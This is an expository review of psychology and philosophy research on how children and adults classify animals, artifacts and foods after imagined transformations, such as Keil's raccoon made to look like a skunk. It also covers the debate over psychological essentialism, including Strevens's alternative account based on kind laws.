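# How people apply everyday concepts to novel transformations and thought experiments

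## What these experiments ask and how to read their answers

One way psychologists and philosophers study everyday concepts is to write a short story in which an object, an animal or a person goes through some strange change, and ask people what it is afterwards. In one of the best-known stories, which the psychologist Frank Keil told to children in the 1980s, doctors dye a raccoon's fur black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of foul-smelling fluid inside its body. The animal now looks and smells like a skunk, and Keil asked the children whether it was a raccoon or a skunk.

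In ordinary life the question hardly comes up, because a raccoon's looks, smell, insides and parentage nearly always go together. The operation creates an *edge case*, in which features that normally occur together are separated and ordinary use of the concept gives no settled verdict. A *vignette* is the short written story that participants make their judgment about. The larger question is whether the meaning of "raccoon", which people learned from ordinary raccoons, already determines whether the word applies to the altered one, and whether researchers can find that out by asking people.

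Many vignettes concern a *natural kind*, a category that people take to exist in nature independently of human purposes, such as tiger, gold or water. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, categories like "dog" and "hurricane" support predictions and explanations in a way that arbitrary groupings do not, such as things that are both round and green (Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls). Other vignettes concern an *artifact*, an object that people make for a purpose, such as a coffeepot or a boat. Some philosophers would count canoes and hand axes as natural kinds too, but psychologists usually separate artifacts from natural kinds because people may explain them differently. In *Concepts and Categories*, Medin and Rips suggest that people see physical causes behind natural categories and the maker's intentions behind artifacts.

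The raccoon story is a *transformation case*, in which a thing of one kind changes until it resembles another kind. In a *discovery case*, only people's knowledge changes, as when a liquid that looks and tastes like water turns out to have a different chemical composition. Participants may give some weight to the altered raccoon's past as an undisputed raccoon, but the liquid has no such past for them to consider.

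### Kind, individual and likeness

A story about change can raise questions of classification (what kind of thing is this?), *numerical identity* (is this the same individual as before?) and similarity (how much does it resemble what it was before?). For the raccoon, the three questions are easy to answer separately. The animal that leaves the operating table is surely the one the doctors put there, and it looks very different, but neither fact decides whether it is a skunk. With an old ship whose planks have all been replaced, the only doubt is whether it is the same ship, since nobody denies that it is a ship.

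The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) introduces a puzzle about numerical identity with two statements that both seem true. If an object really changes, what exists before the change and what exists after it cannot literally be the same thing. But if they are not the same thing, then no object has changed. Aristotle responded by distinguishing accidental changes, which an object survives, from essential changes, which end its existence.

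According to sortalism, a philosophical view, an individual's identity depends on its kind. Fido is a dog, and if he stopped being a dog he would stop existing. If people thought this way, a single question could test both classification and identity. Medin and Rips doubt that ordinary people do. They cite two studies in which participants read about transformations that sometimes moved an object from one everyday kind to another. Participants were readier to call it the same object when the transformation was small, and its kind did not always predict their answers. Medin and Rips treat such science-fiction stories with caution, but the results are a good reason to ask about kind and individual separately.

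Similarity is harder to keep out, because English uses "same" for likeness as well as for identity. *One—But Not the Same*, by Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, contrasts two remarks. Someone says that a friend back from a life-changing semester abroad is not the same person, meaning that her personality has changed. A mother of identical twins tells someone who met one son on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday that these were not the same person, meaning that there were two people.

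To find out which of these the participants had in mind, Schwenkler and colleagues borrowed a vignette from the philosopher Kevin Tobia. Phineas, a railroad worker, survives an explosion that drives an iron spike into his head. He goes from kind to cruel in one version and from cruel to kind in the other. Participants then read about Art, who thinks that Phineas is still the same person, and Bart, who thinks that the original Phineas no longer exists, and marked their own view on a scale from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart). Among the 268 people in the final analysis, the average was 3.32 when Phineas turned cruel and 2.65 when he turned kind. Participants then said how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. When Phineas turned cruel, 92.0 percent answered "one", and when he turned kind, 93.1 percent did.

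So the direction of the moral change affected what people said about "the same person" but made no detectable difference to the head count. Both averages on the ambiguous question were also on Art's side of the midpoint, so even there participants leaned towards a single Phineas. One weakness of the head count is that the vignette describes the doctors' patient as "fortunate to survive", so readers who take this literally have already been told that there is one man.

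Joshua Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, makes the same point using the example of a bank. If the changed man tried to withdraw money, nobody would find it plausible for the bank to refuse him on the ground that he is not Phineas. Researchers still dispute what people mean when they deny that he is the same person. Starmans and Bloom have argued that we can learn about people's notion of similarity from research on moral change, but little about their notion of identity. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, replied that the distinction is important but that similarity alone cannot explain the judgments.

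### Two accounts of how people classify

Researchers write these vignettes largely to test theories of concepts. On the prototype view, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, most everyday concepts have no definition. People learn which features are characteristic of a category, and they place a new thing in the category whose prototype, or typical member, it most resembles overall. Canaries fly, sing and build nests, so people rate them as better examples of birds than penguins. The related exemplar view replaces the prototype with memories of particular members, so a heron counts as a bird because it is like the flamingos and storks one has seen. If overall similarity means mostly looks, smell and behaviour, the altered raccoon should count as a skunk.

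On the theory-based view, a concept includes beliefs about why its members are as they are, and people classify a thing by asking what best explains its features. Medin and Rips give the example of psychiatric clinicians, who gave more weight to symptoms they believed caused other symptoms, even though the official diagnostic manual of the time consisted of rules and symptom lists without a causal theory. In the raccoon case, bleach explains the stripe, so the stripe is not evidence that the animal is a skunk, and people should still count it as a raccoon. A stronger version of the view adds that people believe in a hidden essence even when they cannot say what it is.

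However, we can't count every "raccoon" answer as support for the theory-based view and every "skunk" answer as support for the prototype view. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue in *Respects for Similarity* that similarity is often flexible and depends on the respects in which people compare two things. A defender of similarity can include blood, bones and parentage among those respects, which would make an altered raccoon still, on balance, more like a raccoon. The answer "raccoon" therefore refutes only a version of the prototype view that restricts similarity to *superficial properties*, which are readily observed features such as look, taste, behaviour and use. The alternative to superficial properties is *deep structure*, the hidden features that people think cause the superficial ones, such as genes or chemical composition.

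### Sixty to forty

Suppose a researcher tells 100 adults the raccoon story, and 60 answer "raccoon" and 40 answer "skunk". These numbers are imaginary, but splits of this size are fairly common. The question was a *forced choice*, meaning participants had to pick from a few answers that did not include "both" or "neither". This makes the answers easy to count and stops people from hedging, but some participants may have good reason to hedge. Asking "raccoon or skunk?" also implies that the animal must be one of the two. The result could have at least five different explanations.

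Sixty people may think that parentage determines what an animal is, while forty think that looks and smell do, with each group believing the other is wrong.

There may also be no distinct groups of participants. *Ambivalence* is one person's inclination to give two apparently incompatible answers to the same case. If all 100 participants feel drawn to both answers, slightly more to "raccoon", the forced choice will make similar people look like two opposing groups.

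The word may have two senses. "Mold" has two unrelated meanings (a fungus, and a form for shaping liquids), and "line" has several related ones (a fishing line, a line of people). If "skunk" can mean either a member of the species or anything that looks and smells like one, the 60 and the 40 have answered different questions and do not disagree. Medin and Rips warn that related senses of a word are hard to distinguish from different uses of a single sense, so this explanation is difficult to establish.

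The animal may also be a borderline case, as a man of middling height is for "tall". Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, ties yes-or-no answers to similarity by way of a threshold. One can write the idea as

P(yes) = Φ((s − c) / σ)

where s is the thing's similarity to the concept, c is the threshold, σ is the amount by which judgments vary around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A thing exactly on the threshold gets 50 yeses in 100, and a thing a quarter of σ above it gets 60. Robins and penguins both lie so far above the threshold for "bird" that practically everyone accepts them, although robins are the more typical birds. A curve of this shape came close to the actual answers for 482 items in 17 categories.

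Finally, some people guess because the story bored or confused them. If all 100 guessed at random between the two answers, about one survey in eighteen would have a split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40. It is more plausible that only some of them guessed. If 20 people were sure of "raccoon" and 80 guessed, the split would average 60 to 40.

The split alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but further questions can. The table gives the expected result if a single explanation held for everyone.

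| Explanation | "Both" on offer | Separate ratings of "it is a raccoon" and "it is a skunk" | Confidence | Same question weeks later | New context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups disagree | Few take it | One high, one low | High | Same answers | Little change |
| Each person is ambivalent | Many take it | Both fairly high | Middling | Many switch | Answers follow the side that the context favours |
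| The word has two senses | Many take it, once they notice both senses | Both high, each in its own sense | High | Mostly the same answers | Large change |
| Borderline case | Some take it; "neither" also appeals | Both middling | Low | Many switch | Some change, as the threshold moves |
| Guessing | No clear pattern | Scattered | Low | About half switch | No systematic change |

Asking the same people again is the clearest way to tell whether a 60 to 40 split reflects two settled groups or individuals who waver. If 100 people formed two settled groups, they would split 60 to 40 again and nobody would change their answer. If each person instead had a 60 percent chance of saying "raccoon" each time, the split would again be near 60 to 40, but about 48 people would change their answer. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, ran this kind of test with ordinary categories.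 Thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On less clear items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and frequently contradicted their own earlier answers, so at least some of the disagreement between students came from individuals wavering. With 540 items, few students can have remembered their first answers. A raccoon with a bleached stripe is more memorable, so a participant who repeats an answer about it may only be trying to be consistent.

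Having people rate "it is a raccoon" and "it is a skunk" separately helps distinguish ambivalence from a borderline case. Someone who sees good reason for both answers will rate both claims high, while someone who thinks the animal is only partly each will rate both near the middle. A single scale from "raccoon" to "skunk" loses this difference. Averaging the answers loses more information, since an average at the midpoint can come from 100 people who all chose the middle or from 50 at each end.

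Ambivalence and double meaning are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart. Tobia (2017) reports that people endorse two opposing criteria for membership in a natural kind, and that contextual cues change how they classify. Both findings fit either explanation. Confidence ratings help somewhat, because a person who has settled on one sense of a word can be quite sure of the answer. A better test is to reword the question so that only one sense remains, as the head count did for Phineas. If the split then disappears, ambiguity probably caused it. Offering "both" as an answer is a weaker test than it seems, because it also suggests to participants that "both" is a sensible answer and lets bored participants avoid choosing.

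Three verbs describe results of this kind. Answers *converge* when a large majority of people, roughly four in five or more, give the same answer to the same question about the same case. They *split* when no answer has such a majority, whatever the reason. They *shift* when the pattern of answers changes after researchers keep the physical facts of the case the same but alter something else, such as the wording, the context, the order of the questions, or the moral character of what happens. Answers can shift without splitting, for example when a majority falls from 95 percent to 85. Answers to one question can also converge while answers to another shift. For example, nearly everyone counted one Phineas, but the ratings of Art and Bart changed depending on Phineas's morals.

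## Animals and objects changed into something else

The raccoon story is one of a set that Frank Keil published in 1989. He told children of about five, seven and nine what doctors had done to various animals and artifacts, and asked what each thing was afterwards. In one artifact story, the doctors sawed the handle, spout and base off a coffeepot and sealed the top. They then cut a window in the pot, attached a little stick and filled the pot with bird food. Keil wanted to know whether children thought it was still a coffeepot or now a birdfeeder.

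JoVE's filmed lesson *Categories and Inductive Inferences* explains how to repeat the study. Each child hears eight animal stories and eight artifact stories in random order, each with a picture from before the operation and one from after. A child who answers "both" or invents a "skuncoon" has to choose one or the other. The experimenter then asks for reasons and may challenge the answer, for example by asking why the child calls the animal a raccoon if it looks and smells like a skunk.

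Two coders read the transcripts separately and score each item from 1 to 3. A child who argues that the animal is stinky and stripy, so it must be a skunk, gets a 1. A child who can't decide gets a 2, and a child who insists that it is still a raccoon no matter what it looks like gets a 3. The score measures how firmly a child resists the change over the whole conversation, not just in the first answer. Some of the youngest children may have given in just because an adult kept asking.

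Children of all three ages accepted that the coffeepot had become a birdfeeder, and that a tire made into a rubber shoe was a shoe. Their answers about animals depended on age. Five-year-olds wavered or called the altered raccoon a skunk, while older children increasingly insisted that it was a raccoon. Keil concluded that as children grow up, they rely less on how an animal looks and more on what they understand about biology.

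One could object that the two operations were not equally thorough. The doctors made a real birdfeeder, since it holds seed and birds can eat from it. But they did not make a skunk the way skunks come about, and apart from one sac they left the raccoon's insides alone. A fairer comparison would make the same change to an artifact and a natural object. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, describes such a comparison by Medin and Shoben, who asked people about a straightened banana and a straightened boomerang. People still saw the banana as a banana but saw the boomerang as a stick. However, the boomerang loses its use when straightened and the banana doesn't, so the contrast may have as much to do with function as with whether people made the thing.

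Keil's discovery stories describe new findings about an animal or object that has not been operated on. In the best-known one, the animals on a farm look like horses and people ride them, but scientists find that they have the insides of cows and had cows as parents. Again the youngest children mostly went by looks and said "horse", and older children increasingly said "cow". When the story was about an artifact with a surprising composition or history, children of every age mostly kept the familiar name.

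In the discovery stories, older children stopped calling the farm animals horses when they learned that the animals had the insides and parents of another kind. This helps rule out the possibility that they said "raccoon" in the raccoon stories only because they heard that name first, or because they thought it safest to say that nothing had changed. Either reason would have led them to keep saying "horse" too. But since the insides and the parents always supported the same answer, the stories can't show which of them mattered to the children.

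Asplin repeated the surgery stories with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults, and added animals they were unlikely to know. In one story, surgeons made a hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, look like a goose. She also asked what the altered animal's babies would look like. The seven-year-olds usually said that everything had changed and that the babies would look like the altered animal. The ten-year-olds and adults often said that the animal was still what it had been and would have babies of its original kind.

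Asplin found no difference between answers about familiar and unfamiliar animals. With groups of fifteen, she could easily have missed a small difference, but everyone who expected the familiar animals to have babies of the original kind expected the same of the unfamiliar ones. People who have never heard of a hoatzin can't be recalling facts about hoatzins, so they are probably applying a general rule about living things.

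Some of her participants said that the animal had changed into the new kind but would have babies of the old kind, which she had not expected. They believed that surgery does not change heredity, but they did not think that heredity determined what the animal was. This combination of beliefs is also important in the experiments with adults.

### The bird that came to look like an insect

In Keil's stories, a surgeon changes an animal from the outside. Lance Rips, also in 1989, gave adults stories in which an animal's own body changes. In the accident version, contact with toxic waste makes a bird-like creature look and behave like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind, and their young look like birds. In the maturation version, young creatures called sorps look like birds and naturally grow into insect-like creatures called doons. When two doons mate, their young are sorps.

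Participants rated whether the creature was more similar to a bird or an insect, which it was more typical of, and which it was more likely to be. They judged the creature after its change in the accident story, but in the maturation story they judged the young sorp before it changed. Rips expected people to put the young sorp in the adult's category, much as we think of a tadpole as a young frog rather than a frog as an old tadpole. The time spent in each form does not seem to matter. One species of mayfly lives in the water for a year or more and then flies for less than five minutes, and we still call it a mayfly.

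On a ten-point scale where 1 means bird and 10 means insect, the averages in Rips's graphs are roughly these:

| Creature | More typical of | More likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by toxic waste | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Young sorp, before maturing | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The similarity ratings were almost the same as the typicality ratings. People found the poisoned creature more typical of an insect but, on average, slightly more likely to be a bird. They found the young sorp more typical of a bird but more likely to be an insect.

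To see why this looked so damaging to similarity-based theories, suppose that people classify purely by similarity. Then

P(insect) = F(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ is the creature's similarity to insects, s₂ is its similarity to birds, and F is a function that never falls as the difference grows. Whatever the exact shape of F, a creature that seems more insect-like must be at least as likely to count as an insect. But people found the poisoned creature far more typical of insects than the young sorp, and still thought it less likely to be one. No choice of F can produce that. A general preference for one answer doesn't help either, because it would push both creatures the same way.

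Rips got a related result without describing any strange biological changes. He asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they had ever seen. They judged it about equally similar to both but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas come in many sizes and quarters don't.

Hampton points out in *Similarity and Categorization* that these questions, like "raccoon or skunk?", rule out borderline cases, and that the phrase "more likely to be" invites people to guess at a hidden fact. He also notes that Rips told participants nothing about the changed creature's organs or genetic make-up, so they had to infer these.

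The results may also depend on how people interpret a question about typicality. Hampton suggests in *Concepts in human adults* that a typical bird has to look like a bird, while membership also depends on hidden parts, so people may compare the creature with the category in different respects when the question changes. Robert Goldstone reported some support for this when he found that the gap between similarity and category judgments disappeared if he told participants to consider all the available information when judging which species an animal was more like. Rips's results, like the answer "raccoon", are therefore evidence mainly against theories that limit similarity to appearance.

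The gap between typicality ratings and classification also appears outside science fiction. Hampton found in earlier work that people rate a whale as quite typical of a fish but seldom classify it as one. The whale is a discovery case that most of us know from school.

### Twelve students against twenty

Rips's category averages of 4.5 and 5.8 are both close to the midpoint of the scale, 5.5, so they could come from two groups of participants who gave opposing ratings. In 2007 James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons published a re-test to find out whether this was the case.

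The experiments used sixteen short stories about animals that changed. In one, a hummingbird-like animal turns into a bee-like one, and in another, a horse-like animal gains a zebra's stripes. Each animal "looked and acted just like" one species at the start and another at the end, and in most versions its offspring looked and acted like the first species. The researchers varied the cause of the change (toxic contamination or natural development), the form of the question and, in their last experiment, whether the story mentioned offspring. Looks and behaviour always changed together, so the experiments can't show which counted for more.

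In the first experiment, 32 Princeton students rated both typicality and category. The averages after an accident were like Rips's, 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for category. But few individual students were in the middle. Twelve consistently said that the animal had changed kind, and twenty said that it had not. The students were also far more consistent from story to story than guessing would allow. (Hampton later gave the count as 17 to 12, which omits three students who kept the original kind after an accident but had no clear pattern in the maturation stories.)

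The researchers suspected that asking each student for both ratings had made the answers differ more. A student who has just called an animal typical of a bee may think it unhelpful to give the same answer to the next question. So in the second experiment, each student answered only one kind of question. Of the 32 who judged category, 19 now classified the animal by its looks and behaviour, and eight said it was still its original kind.

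In the third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia had to choose one category before the change and one after it. The researchers expected this to make students reluctant to say that an animal had switched species, but even more of them said so.

| Experiment | Students judging category | Followed looks and behaviour | Kept the original kind after an accident | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
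| Typicality and category together | 32 | 12 (38%) | 20 (62%) | 0 |
| Category alone | 32 | 19 (59%) | 8 (25%) | 5 |
| Forced choice, with offspring | 46 | 37 (80%) | 6 (13%) | 3 |
| Forced choice, offspring left out | 47 | 46 (98%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |

Students who kept the original kind after an accident did not always do so when the animal had simply grown up. Nine of 32 students in the first experiment, five of 32 in the second and five of 46 in the third consistently followed origin, classifying the animal by its offspring in both the accident and the growing-up stories. Only seven of the 110 students who read about offspring showed the pattern Rips had predicted, keeping the original kind after an accident and putting an immature animal in the adult's category.

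It is unclear why the third experiment came out as it did. The students attended a different university and answered on a computer instead of on paper, and the researchers said that differences in motivation or understanding might be responsible. The effect of leaving out the offspring is easier to interpret, although the two groups took part one after the other rather than in random order. Without the offspring, people had one less reason to say the animal was still its original kind. They were also more confident in their answers after the change, averaging 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.0. So most of the students who kept the original kind were probably reasoning from the offspring. If they had believed that no accident can ever change what an animal is, it should not have mattered whether the story mentioned young.

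Hampton and his co-authors argue that the other students need not be going by appearances alone. A bird that now looks and behaves like an insect must have changed a great deal inside, so a person who cares about internal causes can consistently say that it has become an insect. In the first experiment, ten of the twelve students who followed looks and behaviour mentioned offspring or causes in at least some of their written explanations. In the second, about half of such students mentioned only appearance and behaviour. Some of these may have been choosing the most convenient name for the animal without any view about its insides. We can't tell from the answers alone which students did this and which inferred a deep internal change.

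This also explains why older children could say that the dyed raccoon was still a raccoon, while many students said that the hummingbird was no longer a hummingbird. Bleaching an animal's fur gives us no reason to think that anything underneath has changed.

People don't always classify an animal by its parentage, even when the story states it outright. In an earlier experiment, Hampton described the offspring of two zebras, raised on a special experimental diet, that looked and behaved just like a horse and was brown all over. Only a third of the participants agreed that it was really a zebra. Hampton had meant the description to be a clear case of a zebra with misleading looks. Similar problems with other items persisted through four rounds of improved materials and instructions.

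### Changing a little at a time

Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, defended similarity in another way, suggesting that people may compare the final creature with its earlier stages as well as with the category it started in. Suppose an animal has features A₁A₂A₃A₄ and ends up with C₁C₂C₃C₄. These two forms share no features, so nothing links them if the animal changes all at once. If it passes through A₁A₂C₃C₄, the middle form shares two features with each end and links them in a chain. On this account, a gradual change should make people more willing to say that the creature is still what it was.

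Pothos and colleagues argued that someone who believes in hidden essences should be more inclined to think an animal has become a different kind after gradual change than after sudden change. New species evolve through slow change over many generations, whereas a sudden change, like a snake shedding its skin, usually leaves an animal the same kind as before.

The experiment used invented mammal-like aliens called Tristals, shown as diagrams of circles, triangles and crosses, so that ordinary biological knowledge would not affect the answers. In the story, exhaust from a spaceship contaminated the Tristals and changed every feature, either in one step or through an intermediate stage. The 62 students, acting as journalists, decided whether to call the altered creatures Tristals. More of them did so when the change included an intermediate stage, as the chain account predicts. The result was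 only just significant (p = 0.041), and opinion was divided in both groups.

With creatures from Earth, gradual change instead made people less willing to keep the old category. So the chain account may describe how people classify things they know nothing about, but it doesn't help the similarity account explain judgments about birds and insects. The reversal doesn't clearly prove essentialism either, because the prediction assumes that essentialists think about one altered animal the way they think about the evolution of a species. Many people who believe in essences might well think that poison can't change an essence, whether it acts quickly or slowly.

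### Crushed apples and melted clocks

In all of these stories the thing ends up looking like something else, but food prepared in a kitchen often ends up looking like nothing in particular, and cooks still call it by its old name. In 2025 Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be*, compared foods with other things damaged in this way. Their two studies tested 189 people, who were four- and five-year-olds, six- and seven-year-olds, or adults. The first study showed pictures of eight things, including an apple, bread, a cactus and a pencil, which an adult cut up or crushed with a hammer. The second used sixteen things and spoken stories, in which a friend of the researcher removed a thing's insides, crushed it or melted it. The researchers always asked a question of the form "Is this an apple or not an apple?"

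Adults were more willing to keep the old name for foods than for artifacts. In the second study, they kept the name in 96.5 percent of answers about crushed processed foods, such as bread and cheese, and in 90.5 percent of answers about crushed natural foods. For foods with their insides removed, the figures were 79.3 and 65.5 percent. For artifacts such as balls and clocks, adults were about evenly divided in the first study, and in the second they mostly said the object was no longer what it had been.

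Girgis and colleagues take this as evidence that people treat food as its own domain, rather than grouping apples with other natural kinds and bread with other artifacts. Adults in both studies treated foods and artifacts differently, but the explanation is less certain. "Bread", "chocolate" and "cheese" name substances, so half a piece of bread is still bread, whereas "ball" and "pencil" name whole objects with a certain shape. English grammar might therefore produce some of the difference, without any special theory of food. A comparison with crushed chalk or melted wax, which are also substances but not foods, would help settle the question.

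Children's answers were less consistent. In the first study, six- and seven-year-olds usually kept the names of foods. In the second, they kept the name of a crushed processed food in only 58.5 percent of their answers, and that of a crushed natural food in 40.0 percent. The second study used stories instead of pictures and had more items to judge, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

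### Where adults agree

Adults agree about several of these cases, if agreement means that roughly four in five or more give the same answer. In the third experiment by Hampton, Estes and Simmons, nearly 99 percent of students' answers about an animal before its change named the species it resembled at the time. This included cases where the animal was about to grow naturally into something else, for which Rips had expected the opposite, based on the example of the tadpole. In about 95 percent of answers, students also said that an animal that had come to look and act like another species now belonged to that species, provided they heard nothing about its young. Nearly all adults also accept that crushed bread is bread.

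People disagree about what an animal is when it looks and acts like one species but has parents or offspring of another. When the offspring took after the original animal, between 38 and 80 percent of people went by looks and behaviour, so the form of the question can determine whether they appear divided or close to agreement. People split about two to one over the zebra raised to look like a horse. There is little evidence from adults about the surgically altered raccoon. Asplin tested only fifteen adults, who often said that such animals were still the same kind.

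Most students followed the same rule in story after story, so guessing can't explain why their answers were divided. They seem to have split into two groups. But the groups changed size when the researchers changed the question, which would be odd if every student already had a settled view of what makes something a bird. Hampton, Estes and Simmons did not retest the same students weeks later, so many students may have picked a rule for the first story and stuck to it.

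## The belief that kinds have hidden essences

The older children in Keil's study insisted that the dyed raccoon was still a raccoon, although a nine-year-old is unlikely to know exactly what makes an animal a raccoon. In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony suggested a reason people can be sure of a classification they can't fully explain. Their hypothesis, *psychological essentialism*, is that people believe a hidden essence makes a thing the kind of thing it is, whether or not such an essence exists.

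Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001), in *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*, put the hypothesis in two parts. People act as if a category has properties that decide what belongs to it, and as if those same properties cause the features we can easily see. For tigers, the belief would be:

People who believe that tigers have a hidden essence think that some property both makes an animal a tiger and causes the stripes, fierceness and other features typical of tigers.

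A person can believe this without having any particular E in mind, just as someone whose bicycle has disappeared can believe that somebody stole it without suspecting anyone in particular. Medin and Ortony call such a belief an *essence placeholder*. People may later specify the essence, for example as DNA, or they may never do so. The belief also allows for unusual tigers. Things can go wrong as an animal develops, so an albino with three legs can still have whatever makes it a tiger.

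Unlike a definition, an essence of this kind is supposed to cause a thing's typical features. The review *Psychological essentialism in children*, by Gelman, illustrates the difference with grandmothers. A grandmother is defined as the mother of somebody's parent, but that doesn't cause her grey hair, whereas a tiger's essence is supposed to cause its stripes. Essentialists disagree about whether people also think that every tiger must have the essence and that only tigers can.

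The hypothesis describes what people believe, and the belief may be false. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls it a cognitive bias and says it misdescribes even biological species. The members of a species do not all share an identical inner property, and biologists distinguish species by looking at interbreeding populations. Medin made the same point about wastebaskets, which probably have no essence even if we act as though they do. He thought the belief could still be useful because it encourages people to look for causes. But if people classify an altered animal by an essence that doesn't exist, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

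### Four beliefs and how to test them

Children can't point to an essence, so psychologists test for other beliefs that should accompany a belief in essences. Gelman listed six in 2003, including the expectation that members of a category share properties one hasn't yet observed. Four of the six matter most for stories about change, and Gelman's recent review includes a task for each.

| Belief | Question | Essentialist answer |
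|---|---|---|
| Categories have sharp, objective boundaries | Feppy, who comes from far away, and all his friends say that a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal. Could they be right? | No |
| A thing's kind is stable under change | Someone makes a porcupine look like a cactus. Which is it now? | A porcupine |
| Animals have inborn potential | A newborn rabbit grows up with monkeys and never sees another rabbit. Will it prefer carrots or bananas? | Carrots |
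| Something hidden causes the visible features | Someone takes out everything inside a dog. Is it still a dog, and can it still bark? | No to both |

Gelman suggests that all of these beliefs rest on the assumption that some categories exist independently of us, just as individual dogs do. However, people can hold some of the beliefs without the others. They seem to essentialize gold, which has no inborn potential because it isn't born, and adolescence, which everyone grows out of. Children of six to eight who learn that a characteristic is inborn don't conclude that it can never change. Some of Asplin's participants thought that a surgically altered animal had become a new kind but would have babies of the old kind, so they too accepted inborn potential without stability. One essentialist answer therefore doesn't show that a person would give the other three.

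### Dogs without bones and cows among pigs

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, ran the best-known tests of the last two beliefs. They suspected that Keil's raccoon stories had underestimated young children, because the stories set looks against insides and made children choose between two animals, which even philosophers find hard. A child should find it easier to say whether a dog is still a dog after losing a part, when there is no other animal it could have become.

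The researchers asked 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds about seven things whose insides matter (a turtle, a dog, an egg, a banana, a book, a pencil and a car) and three containers (a jar, a toy box and a refrigerator). For each one, children imagined removing the insides, removing the outermost layer, or moving the thing. A dog, for example, might lose its blood and bones, lose its fur, or stand up. The researchers then asked whether it was still a dog and whether it could still bark and eat dog food. The table gives the percentage of answers in which children said the thing had changed.

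| | Insides removed | Outer layer removed | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insides matter: no longer the same kind of thing | 72 | 35 | 12 |
| Insides matter: no longer works as before | 92 | 29 | 15 |
| Containers: no longer the same kind of thing | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Containers: no longer works as before | 20 | 23 | 7 |

The children rarely thought it mattered when a thing moved, so they weren't just saying that any change matters. They also understood that a jar is still a jar without its jam. The percentage for function is 20 points higher than the one for kind, so in at least a fifth of the answers about dogs, eggs and the rest, a child must have said that the thing no longer worked but was still what it had been.

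These results are fairly weak evidence for a belief in essences, though. Removing a dog's blood and bones takes away much more of the dog than removing its fur, so a child could answer correctly just by considering how much was left. The results were also similar for books, pencils and cars. Children evidently know that a book needs pages, but they needn't believe in a hidden essence of books to know that.

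The stories about upbringing are a better test because nobody can see the relevant property yet. In one, Edith the cow goes to a pig farm just after birth, where pigs look after her and she never sees another cow. Twenty-five children, aged four to five and a half, saw a picture of the pigs and a picture of Edith as a calf, with her tail out of view. They then said whether the grown-up Edith would have a straight or a curly tail, and whether she would moo or oink. Four other stories followed the same plan, including one about a kangaroo among goats. Another 25 children, who heard about animals growing up with their own kind, answered 85 percent of the questions correctly, so most of them knew what cows and pigs are like.

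Gelman and Wellman write that children hearing about Edith nearly always answered according to her species. This slightly overstates the result for questions about bodies, where 67 percent of answers followed species. Children followed species more often on questions about behaviour. But when the researchers asked twelve other four-year-olds about the same animals as babies, those children said 87 percent of the time that the babies already behaved like adults, so the answers about mooing may not show that children believe in a potential that emerges later. The answers about bodies are more informative. Children said the babies had adult features such as a pouch only 40 percent of the time, significantly less often than children expected the grown animals to have them. Many children seem to have expected an animal to develop a feature that it didn't have yet and that none of its companions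 had.

The children might simply have recalled what cows are like, because they had heard the word "cow". Gelman and Wellman therefore told another 25 four-year-olds about seeds, such as one that a girl takes out of a watermelon and plants in a cornfield, and avoided calling it a watermelon seed. The older half of the group chose the plant the seed came from for 6.0 of the 7 seeds on average. The younger half averaged 4.2, not reliably better than the 3.5 expected from guessing. They weren't guessing, though, since seven of the twelve were right about all or nearly all of the seeds and the other five were wrong about all or nearly all of them. Perhaps those five didn't yet know that seeds turn into plants.

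### Could people manage without essences?

In 2000 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that results like these can be explained without assuming that children believe in essences. As Ahn and colleagues present it, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People believe in causal laws of the form "something about being an X causes Y". Strevens calls these K-laws, for "kind laws". For example, something about being a tiger causes stripes.
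2. Anyone who believes such laws can predict an animal's features from its kind. If something about being a cow causes mooing, Edith will moo, and there is no need to consider the pigs.
3. People can also work out an animal's kind from its features, unless they learn that the features came about in some other way. Stripes are evidence that an animal is a tiger, but not when they belong to a costume.
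4. Neither kind of reasoning requires an opinion about what the "something" is, or a belief that it is an essence.
5. K-laws therefore explain the experiments as well as essences do while assuming less, so we have no good reason to credit people with a belief in essences.

The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because both involve a hidden "something". According to K-laws, for each typical feature of tigers, something about being a tiger causes it, while according to essentialism, a single thing about being a tiger causes all of them. Essentialism implies the K-laws, but the K-laws don't imply a single essence, just as the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that all children have the same one.

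Ahn and colleagues, who include Gelman and Medin, reply that even young children have some idea of what the "something" is, namely that it has to do with birth, parentage and insides. By age seven, for instance, children expect a child's physical features to come from the birth parents, not adoptive ones. Ahn and colleagues also cite the seeds, since the children never heard what kind of seed each one was. Strevens could answer this fairly easily by adding a law that something about coming from an apple makes a seed grow into an apple tree.

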